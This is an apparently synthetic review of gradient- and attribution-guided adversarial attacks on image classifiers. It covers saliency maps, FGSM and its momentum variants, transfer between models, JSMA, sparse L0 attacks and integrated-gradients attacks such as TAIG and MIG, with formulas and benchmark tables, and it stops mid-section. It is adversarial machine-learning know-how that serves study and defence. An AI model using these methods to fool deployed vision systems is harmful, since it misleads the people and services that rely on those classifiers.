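# Gradient-based importance maps as guides for adversarial perturbations, and the limits of additive importance scores

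## Importance maps, perturbations and transfer between models

An importance map estimates how much each pixel of an image, or each internal feature of a neural network, matters to the network's output. Researchers build these maps to explain what an image classifier responds to. The maps are also used to design adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Because the attacker can change only so much, it helps to know where a change will have the most effect. In most of this work, the attacker cannot see inside the target classifier, so they develop the change on a different model and rely on it to fool the target too.

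### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned in training, adds constants and applies a non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The array of activations that one layer produces for an image is a feature map. The network finally produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The label is the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole network as a chain of functions, one per layer, with softmax last.

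Because the network is a chain of this kind, one can compute the gradient of any output with respect to the pixels or the activations at any layer. The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel value, how fast the logit changes when that value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard approximation that, for a small change δ to an image x, the output f(x + δ) is roughly f(x) plus the sum over all pixels of the gradient at x times δ. The absolute value of each gradient entry serves as that pixel's score, and the scores form a saliency map. These maps tend to look noisy and do not always match what people consider the important parts of a picture.

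The linear approximation holds only near the original image. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into a very large number of regions, and within each one the gradient is constant and the approximation is exact. Once a change moves the image into another region, some ReLU has switched on or off and the old gradient no longer applies.

### Perturbations and their budgets

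An adversarial perturbation is the difference between the original image and the altered one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that, for every network and every image it tested, there was a nearly indistinguishable image that the network misclassified. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, the target class.

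A perturbation without a limit would be trivial, since the attacker could just replace the picture, so every attack works within a perturbation budget. Three ways of measuring the budget are common:

- L-infinity limits the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel, each by up to that amount.
- L0 limits the number of pixels that change, and leaves the size of each change free.
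- L2 limits the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, which can stay small when many pixels change a little.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It works on the loss J, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y, and it takes one step:

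x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here ε is the L-infinity budget. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

A linear model with three pixels illustrates the method. Suppose the model multiplies the pixel values by the weights 1, −3 and 2, adds them up, subtracts 0.6, and outputs "cat" if the resulting score is above zero. For the image (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the score is 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the label is "cat". The gradient of the score is the list of weights. To lower the score, the method moves each pixel by ε = 0.1 against the sign of its weight.

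| Pixel | Value | Weight (gradient) | Value × weight | Value after the step | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The score falls by 0.6 to −0.2 and the label flips, although changing any single pixel within the budget could not have flipped it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by this kind of accumulation. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn, so in an image with many thousands of inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. For a linear model, the method finds exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. On a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

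Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how close they come. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to explain adversarial examples, and cited the success of the crude fast-gradient method as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where the linear regions begin and end along a line through input space. The original image and its fast-gradient version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity between the two images, but the network could still be approximately linear there, because a count of borders does not measure how sharply the gradient changes at each one.

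If the gradient becomes outdated as the image changes, it can be recomputed. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the iterative version, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and clips any pixel whose change exceeds the budget. With ten steps and a budget of 16/255, for example, each step changes a pixel by 1.6/255.

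In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) kept a running total of the gradients from all steps so far and changed each pixel according to the sign of that total. A decay factor sets the weight of older gradients. The total keeps the direction of the changes steadier, so an unusual gradient at one step has less effect on the result.

### Transfer

All of these methods need gradients, so the attacker needs a model whose weights they can access, called the surrogate model. The attacker then tries the finished image on a victim model, without having seen its weights or queried it before. Transferability is the degree to which images made on the surrogate also fool victim models.

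*Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that a relatively large fraction of adversarial images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on separate data. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so the same perturbation direction causes errors in all of them. In their test on handwritten digits, when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A very different classifier, which responds to the distance from stored patterns, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Shared linear behaviour therefore seems to explain much of this transfer, but not all of it.

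The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of perturbed images that a model misclassifies. The usual test images come from a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain and described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). The organisers gathered pictures that no public dataset had used, labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet (a standard collection with 1,000 classes) and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 of these for development. The contest's L-infinity budget varied between 4/255 and 16/255. Later work mostly uses 16/255, and according to the 2016 paper on the iterative method, people notice at most a little noise at that level. The set of 1,000 remains in use. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), for example, evaluates its attack on an ImageNet-compatible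 set of that size.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran over a hundred attacks under these conditions. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in percent, for adversarial images made using ResNet-50, a convolutional network. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

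| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

Plain iteration makes the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate but less successful than a single step on the other models. Dong and colleagues compare this to underfitting and overfitting in model training. In their account, a single step underfits the surrogate because it follows one gradient too far, while plain iteration overfits because it settles into a weakness specific to the surrogate. Their remedy was to add momentum to the iteration. In their own test from Inception-v3 to its successor Inception-v4, this raised the success rate from 22.8% with plain iteration to 48.8%, compared with 28.2% for the one-step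 method. The gain over a single step is much smaller in some other pairings, as the VGG-16 column shows.

The formula that Wang and colleagues use counts every wrong label, including those that a victim model would have produced on the clean image. All three methods score between 39.7% and 40.6% on one victim, a network trained to resist adversarial images. Because these rates are so similar, they probably reflect the network's ordinary errors more than the attacks. The momentum method is also older and now serves as a baseline. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which searches for the perturbation in the internal code of an image generator, reports 71.3% from ResNet-50 to a ViT. The experiments are separate, so comparing this rate with the 14.5% gives only a rough guide to progress.

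Targeted attacks have been far harder to transfer than non-targeted ones. The team that won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest with the momentum method saw no transfer when it aimed at a target class. Most of the evidence on importance maps concerns non-targeted attacks.

### Two meanings of "important"

A feature can be called "important" because the current decision rests on it or because changing it would alter the decision. These two senses differ in the three-pixel model. Pixel 1 contributes the most to the original image's score, 0.9 out of a total of 1.0 before the constant, so the label "cat" rests mainly on it, yet the score is least sensitive to changes in that pixel. Pixel 2 has the largest gradient, although it currently counts against "cat".

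*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same point with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A saliency map highlights the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the "rooster" score. The gradient explains changes in the score rather than the score itself.

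To attack the surrogate itself, an attacker more or less needs to know only how it reacts to small changes. Whether this is enough for transfer is less clear, because the victim model may react differently to small changes but still rely on the same parts of the object. In that case, a map of the parts the surrogate relies on could be the better guide. This is a conjecture about how models resemble each other, and only experiments on victim models can settle it.

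### Three ways to use a map

The fast gradient sign method takes the direction of each change from the gradient but ignores the gradient's size. Pixels 1 and 2 both moved by 0.1, though one mattered three times as much as the other. An importance map keeps the sizes, and an attack can use the map in three ways.

An attacker can use the importance map to choose which pixels to change. This suits an L0 budget, and the early Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack is an example, which Noack and colleagues describe as modifying pixels with large gradients. The choice takes some care even in the toy model, because a pixel's effect on the score also depends on how far its value can change. Pixel 3 has twice the gradient of pixel 1, but it is already dark, so turning it fully black lowers the score by only 0.4, while blacking out pixel 1 lowers it by 0.9.

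An attack can also use the importance map to scale the change at each pixel, so that high-scoring pixels move further than low-scoring ones. One method in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues does this in steps, with larger weights for larger gradients. It scores 45.6% on VGG-16 and 9.5% on ViT, compared with 36.5% and 7.5% for plain iteration, but momentum alone does better on both. Any gain from scaling is surprising, because in a linear model under an L-infinity budget, moving a pixel by less than the full amount can only weaken the attack. The benefit therefore has to come from the networks' non-linearity or from differences between surrogate and victim.

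The remaining use of importance maps changes the attack's loss and lets the attack alter any pixel. The attack maximises a loss built on a hidden layer's feature map, with each feature weighted by its importance, instead of the ordinary classification loss. The hope is that features that matter to one model also matter to others.

All three uses rely on estimates that may be too simple. Most maps are single-dimension estimates, which consider one feature at a time, one layer, or one criterion of importance. Attacks then treat the results as additive scores, as if the effect of changing many features together were the sum of their separate scores. This is exactly right in the three-pixel model, where 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.6. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on changes to the others, and an attack changes thousands at once. The sum is also doubtful because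 a fast-gradient perturbation has been found to leave the linear region it started in, so the gradient that produced the scores is no longer the network's gradient once the perturbation is complete. It is harder to say how much this weakens an attack in practice, because additive scores can be wrong about the total effect and still put the pixels in a useful order.

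## Choosing pixels by input gradients

The most direct way to use a saliency map in an attack is to rank the pixels by their gradients and change the highest-ranked ones. The gradients can be those of the predicted class's score, as in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), or those of the loss, which most attacks use. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, note that the gradient gives only the direction of change and the relative importance of the places to perturb. The attacker must decide separately how much to change each pixel.

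### The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that ranks pixels using input gradients. The gradient of the target class alone is a poor guide for such an attack. To turn a handwritten 0 into a 7, for example, brightening a pixel that raises the score for 7 achieves little if it raises the score for 9 even more. JSMA therefore computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, which has 784 × 10 entries for 28 × 28 images of ten digits.

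The attack reduces each pixel's ten derivatives to two numbers. Call the derivative of the target class a, and the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes b. The score for brightening the pixel is

S = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0; otherwise S = a · |b|

Brightening the pixel must not lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Among pixels that meet both conditions, the product favours those with a large effect on both quantities. For darkening, both sign conditions reverse. Because b is a sum over the other classes, a pixel can qualify even if brightening it raises the output of the target's closest competitor, as long as the remaining classes' outputs fall by more in total.

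The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score the pixels and pick the best.
3. Change the chosen pixel by a fixed amount θ.
4. Drop it from the search if it is now fully black or white.

The loop ends when the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. It is greedy, since it never undoes an earlier change. Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, so every chosen pixel becomes white at once, although the derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. They had found that smaller steps required changing more pixels.

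On LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the attack reached its target in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, which covered 30,000 images with all nine wrong digits as targets for each. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time. People still named about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. The small number of pixels needed was striking in 2015, but the result is now of historical interest because the network was small and undefended and the attacker had full access to its weights.

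### Why it searches pairs

The two conditions turned out to be so strict that very few single pixels met them. Papernot and colleagues therefore applied the conditions to pairs, after adding up the derivatives of the two pixels. In the following example, neither pixel qualifies alone:

| Change | Target class (a) | Other classes, summed (b) | Meets both conditions? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
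| Pixel p | +3 | +1 | No, the other classes rise | 0 |
| Pixel q | −1 | −3 | No, the target class falls | 0 |
| p and q together | +2 | −2 | Yes | 4 |

Each pixel makes up for the other's flaw. But the pair's score is still a sum of first derivatives, each computed with the other pixel held fixed, so it relaxes the conditions without measuring interaction, the extra effect of changing the two pixels together. For example, Papernot and colleagues also trained a toy network with two inputs to compute the logical AND. When both inputs are near 0, both derivatives are near zero and so is their sum, yet raising both inputs to 1 flips the output.

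The choice of outputs to differentiate also affects how strict the conditions are. Papernot and colleagues used the values before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme derivatives. With probabilities, the two conditions would be equivalent. Probabilities sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero, b equals −a for every pixel, and the score is a². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest target gradients, so there is no need to search over pairs.

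Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran both versions on an undefended digit classifier, counting for each image only the target class that took the fewest steps. Both versions always succeeded, but the one based on probabilities, which simply ranks pixels by one gradient, changed 17.9 pixels on average, while the one based on logits changed 52.0. The probability version probably needed fewer changes because the gradient of the target probability weights each rival class by its current probability, whereas the sum over logits weights all rivals equally.

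The probability version fails badly where the softmax saturates. Defensive distillation is a retraining method that pushes the probability gradients towards zero. Against a network retrained this way, the probability version succeeded on 0.1% of the digits, while the logit version still succeeded on all of them.

### The maximal variant and the cost of the search

JSMA requires the attacker to name a target class and to decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their maximal variant scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, including changes that lower the model's output for the true class. It repeatedly applies the highest-scoring change until the model assigns any wrong label. On digits, it always succeeded and changed 14.9 pixels on average. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes,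 it succeeded on 99.9% of the images and changed 17.4 pixels on average.

These counts are lower than the 2015 figure of 32 pixels partly because any wrong label will do, which makes the task easier. Under the variants' own test conditions, on the undefended networks used to compare probabilities and logits, the maximal variant needed fewer changes than the original method on digits (14.1 against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). When each step changed a pixel by only 0.1 and no pixel could move by more than 0.5, the number of changed pixels on digits rose to 31.5, while the total length of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

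The computation needed to search over pairs grows quickly with image size. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on such images in less than a second each. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and therefore about 11.3 billion pairs, which the attack would have to score again after every change. The maximal variant multiplies this work by the number of classes. Searching groups of three or more pixels would loosen the conditions further but require even more computation.

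### The budget decides whether a ranking helps

JSMA works under an L0 budget. Under other budgets, the same ranking can be useless or harmful. The table shows how much three ways of allocating the budget change the output of a linear model with weights 3, 1 and 0.1, when all three pixels have room to move.

| Budget | All pixels equally | Top pixel only | In proportion to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
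| L-infinity limit of 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| L2 limit of 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| L0 limit of one pixel, changed by 1 | not allowed | 3 | not allowed |

Under the L-infinity limit, changing one pixel does not use up any of the allowance for the others. Leaving out the two weaker pixels therefore loses more than a quarter of the effect without allowing a larger change to the strongest one. The attack needs only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Under an L2 limit, the pixels share one allowance and the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so the sizes in the map matter. Under an L0 limit of one pixel, the attacker can use the map to choose which pixel to change, since choosing the wrong one would cut the effect from 3 to 1 or 0.1.

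An L0 budget makes the attacker depend on the pixel ranking, but it also lets each chosen pixel change by its full range, and a deep network's gradient is least reliable over such large changes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares the budgets commonly used on CIFAR-10 and finds that two permitted perturbations can lie much further apart under L0 than under L1, L2 or L-infinity, which makes the loss surface more rugged. A map that looks ideal in theory may therefore be a poor guide under an L0 budget, the one setting that requires it.

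### Masks that scale each update

When an attack scales its changes by the map, the map acts as a soft mask that multiplies each pixel's update by its saliency. *MS-GAGA* (2025), an attack that perturbs AI-generated images, uses the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) · |g|

where α is the step size, gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current image, and |g| is the saliency map of the original image. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. At the first step the two gradients are the same, and the sign of a number times its absolute value is the number itself. The mask therefore cancels the sign function and gives back ordinary gradient ascent. Later steps combine the current direction with the original sizes.

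With the weights 3, 1 and 0.1, the first update moves the pixels in the ratio 30 : 10 : 1, which gives the largest change in output for a given L2 norm. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the output has moved by only 0.33 when the top pixel reaches the limit (see the last column of the table). The other pixels can also reach it if the attack continues, but the weakest needs thirty times as many steps as the strongest.

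Other attacks use coarser or learned masks. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) adds up the binarised saliency maps of many training images, then enlarges a single shared perturbation where the total is high and shrinks it elsewhere. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a network to produce the mask along with the perturbation. The paper objects to cutting out the foreground object instead, because the edge of the cut-out can become visible and every part of the object receives the same weight. *Guessing Smart* (2018) derives its mask from the difference between the current adversarial image and the original, and keeps the total length of each step the same, so the mask only redistributes the change.

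The clearest measured benefit is a reduction in the overall size of the perturbation. *CAMERAS* (2021) let an iterative attack on ResNet-50 change the salient regions freely and restricted it elsewhere. Its saliency map comes from class activation mapping, which uses hidden layers and not pixel gradients alone. The norm of the perturbation fell by 56.5% on average across the ImageNet validation images, while the network remained 99.99% confident in the wrong label. The attack required access to the model's internals. The comparison was with an unmasked attack, so it doesn't show how much a mask of equal area elsewhere in the image would have reduced the norm.

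Some methods instead use a mask to protect salient pixels from change. *MediaEval 2019* (2019) uses a network to predict where people are likely to look and suppresses changes there, so that the perturbation is harder to notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) removes the perturbation from salient pixels while training a robust model, to preserve the evidence for the correct label. "Salient" means something different in each case, and a map that predicts human attention does not necessarily mark the pixels to which a classifier is sensitive.

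### Sparse attacks since 2024

The strongest recent L0 attacks still use gradients, but none of them simply changes the pixels at the top of a saliency map. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, avoid an explicit ranking. They replace the count of changed features with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise, in which a change of size d counts as

d² / (d² + σ), with σ = 0.001

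A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. At every step, the attack lowers the sum of this count and the classification loss, then resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the network and falls otherwise. Changes build up over many steps, so the gradient still influences which features survive.

On an undefended ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the median successful perturbation altered 5 of the 150,528 input values. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model tested, the median was 32 values, compared with 52 for the best of the fast earlier attacks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a smoothed count, and extends it to whole pixels and groups of pixels.

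*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) also ranks pixels, but its scores accumulate across steps. The attack keeps a score and a separate planned change for every pixel. At each step, it updates each score using the gradient times the planned change, and applies only the changes planned for the top-scoring pixels. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, it restarts from random scores. One version updates the planned changes for the selected pixels only, and the other updates them for all pixels.

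Zhong and Liu compared Sparse-PGD with two older attacks on CIFAR-10, limiting each attack to 20 pixels. PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step and then cuts the perturbation back to 20 pixels. Sparse-RS swaps pixels at random, without using gradients, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of the two versions. The ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, succeeds on an image if either Sparse-PGD version or Sparse-RS does.

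| How the model was trained | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L-infinity attacks, with generated data | 87.4 | 25.2 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Against L1 attacks | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, TRADES variant | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

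Changing 20 pixels is enough to defeat the ordinary model completely. The last two rows show that random swaps succeed far more often than the gradient attack on models trained against Sparse-PGD, so a defender can make the gradient misleading without making the model equally robust to other attacks. Sparse perturbations are also easy to detect statistically. The detector in *USAD* (2026) caught Sparse-PGD perturbations of 10 to 100 pixels in nearly every configuration.

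Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat these attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), however, σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the ensemble did on a set of public robust CIFAR-10 models. Cinà and colleagues counted single colour values, compared σ-zero with individual attacks and gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps each, whereas the later test counted whole pixels, used the full ensemble and ran each of its members for 10,000 steps. A claim that one sparse attack is the strongest therefore depends on the unit of the budget and on the computing time.

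The 2026 paper also directly measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing one pixel. It stopped a search partway, used the gradient to predict how much each unused pixel would help at its best value, then made each change and measured the actual effect. On ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On two robust ImageNet models, changes to the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to bring the image closer to misclassification, but on average they moved it slightly further away. The models' responses were also most non-linear for the pixels with the largest gradients. On the models trained against Sparse-PGD, the ranking was reversed.

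The gradient was a better guide to other decisions. For pixels already in the perturbation, it predicted fairly well which ones the attack could drop without losing much effectiveness, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 on the robust ImageNet models. Its sign also gave some information about how to set a new pixel. A pixel has eight extreme values, with each of its three colour channels fully on or off. The value indicated by the sign was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the public robust CIFAR-10 models, compared with 12.5% by chance.

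The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, follows from these measurements. It swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but draws the new ones with a mild preference for high gradient scores. A pixel two standard deviations above the average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The sign of the gradient sets each new pixel's value, and the attack keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. It also avoids proposing a pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

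In 17 of 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it, while using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. Accepting every swap without checking the loss raised the share of unbroken images by 9.1 to 29.2 points. The ranking of new pixels mattered much less. On the two models used to choose the settings, a mild preference for high-ranked pixels beat a uniformly random choice by 1.4 and 0.2 points, but did worse than random without the rule against repeats. Following the ranking more closely raised the share of unbroken images from 7.4% to 13.0% on one model and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

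These results concern only the attacked model, so a ranking that adds little here could still help or hurt transfer to other models. The researchers measured the real effects of adding one pixel and of dropping another, and the sum of the two correlated with the effect of the swap at 0.95 to 1.00. The effects of two pixels were therefore close to additive, and most of the ranking's error came from using a gradient to predict the effect of fully changing a single pixel. The test covered only one addition and one removal at a time, and additivity across all the pixels an attack changes is a much stronger condition.

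## Attribution along a path from a baseline

A saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. An attribution is a pixel's share of the output, measured relative to a baseline input such as a black image. The two can rank pixels differently, as in the three-pixel model. Several attacks published since 2022 use attributions instead of gradients to set the direction of each step, and their perturbations often transfer better to other models.

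### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is saturated and its gradient is 0, so a saliency map would mark the input as irrelevant, although resetting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Relative to a baseline of 0, the input should receive an attribution of 1, because nothing else can account for the change in output.

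Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For feature i of an input x with baseline x′, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

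### Why the scores add up

The scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, write g(α) for the output at point α of the path. By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the integrated-gradients scores, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). The argument still holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, as long as the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, usually between 20 and 300, so the computed scores satisfy the equality only approximately.

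Completeness puts the attributions in the same units as the model's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that this property gives meaning to their magnitude and sign. In the three-pixel model with a black baseline, the attributions are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4. They sum to 1.0, the difference between the model's output for the image (0.4) and for the black baseline (−0.6).

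However, completeness fixes only the sum of the attribution scores, and many different sets of scores have the same sum. A later section discusses impossibility results about what complete methods can reveal.

### The choice of baseline and path

The attribution for the saturating function depends on the baseline. At x = 2, it is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output, and they suggest a black image for image classifiers. With that baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier relies on it being black, because its value is the same as in the baseline. Another option is to average the scores over many random baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) reports that the scores then sum to the output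 minus the mean output of the baselines.

The path matters as well. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and the credit depends on the route:

| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

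On the straight line, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so it alone determines the output and gets all the credit. If x₁ rises first, the output doesn't change until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the credit. The attributions in every row satisfy completeness.

The main argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. But averaging over all orders also preserves this symmetry, and the 2017 paper concedes that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that each set of axioms that singles out the straight line fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

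### TAIG: attributions as attack directions

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, put attributions into an iterative attack, which they call TAIG. It computes integrated gradients for f, the logit of the correct class, with a black baseline, and repeats the update

x ← x − α · sign(IG(f, x))

where α is now the step size. TAIG-S uses the straight path. TAIG-R uses a random path made of short straight pieces. Its turning points lie at regular intervals along the straight line, but each is shifted by random noise of up to τ per pixel. The attack computes integrated gradients on every piece, with the start of the piece as the baseline, and adds them up. In the experiments, both versions mostly used 30 points per path, and τ was equal to the perturbation budget.

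On the straight path, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is never negative, because no pixel value is below the black baseline, so it cannot reverse the sign of the attribution. TAIG-S therefore moves each pixel against the sign of the gradient averaged over darkened copies of the image. The size of the attribution does not affect the step, except that exactly black pixels have zero attribution and do not move.

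The tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly. Every attack used 3,000 gradient computations per image. The table gives the mean success rate on five convolutional victim models at a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | How it obtains its direction | Mean success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SI | Averages gradients over a few darkened copies | 56.0 |
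| NI-VT | Corrects the gradient using nearby images | 58.2 |
| TAIG-S | Averages gradients over 30 darkened copies | 63.8 |
| LinBP | Skips some non-linear functions when computing gradients | 85.1 |
| TAIG-R | Averages gradients over darkened copies with noise | 88.2 |

SI and TAIG-S do nearly the same thing, and their results are fairly close. Most of TAIG-R's advantage comes from adding noise to the path. Its lead over LinBP was wider against six defences, such as networks that clean the image first, with averages of 70.8% for TAIG-R and 45.2% for LinBP. In targeted attacks with a larger budget of 0.1, TAIG-R reached 26.0%, LinBP 10.1% and TAIG-S 5.2%.

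Huang and Kong replaced the plain gradient with attributions inside other attacks. An attack that combines momentum with random resizing rose from 52.7% to 74.6% with the straight path and to 91.9% with the random path. These versions ran for the same number of steps as the original but computed about 30 times as many gradients. The extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain, since LinBP stayed at 85.1% with 3,000 gradients instead of 300, but the resizing attack was not tested this way.

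### MIG: momentum, and transfer to transformers

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, combined integrated gradients with momentum. At step t, their attack MIG updates the momentum total with the attributions Δₜ for the current image instead of the gradient:

gₜ = μ · gₜ₋₁ + Δₜ / ‖Δₜ‖₁

xₜ = Clip(xₜ₋₁ + α · sign(gₜ))

Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps any one step from dominating the total, and Clip keeps the perturbation within the budget. Because this rule adds the sign where TAIG subtracts it, the attributed output must be one that the attack is meant to increase, such as the negative of the true class's probability. The attack takes 25 steps, uses 20 points per path and sets the decay factor μ to 1, so earlier steps count as much as later ones.

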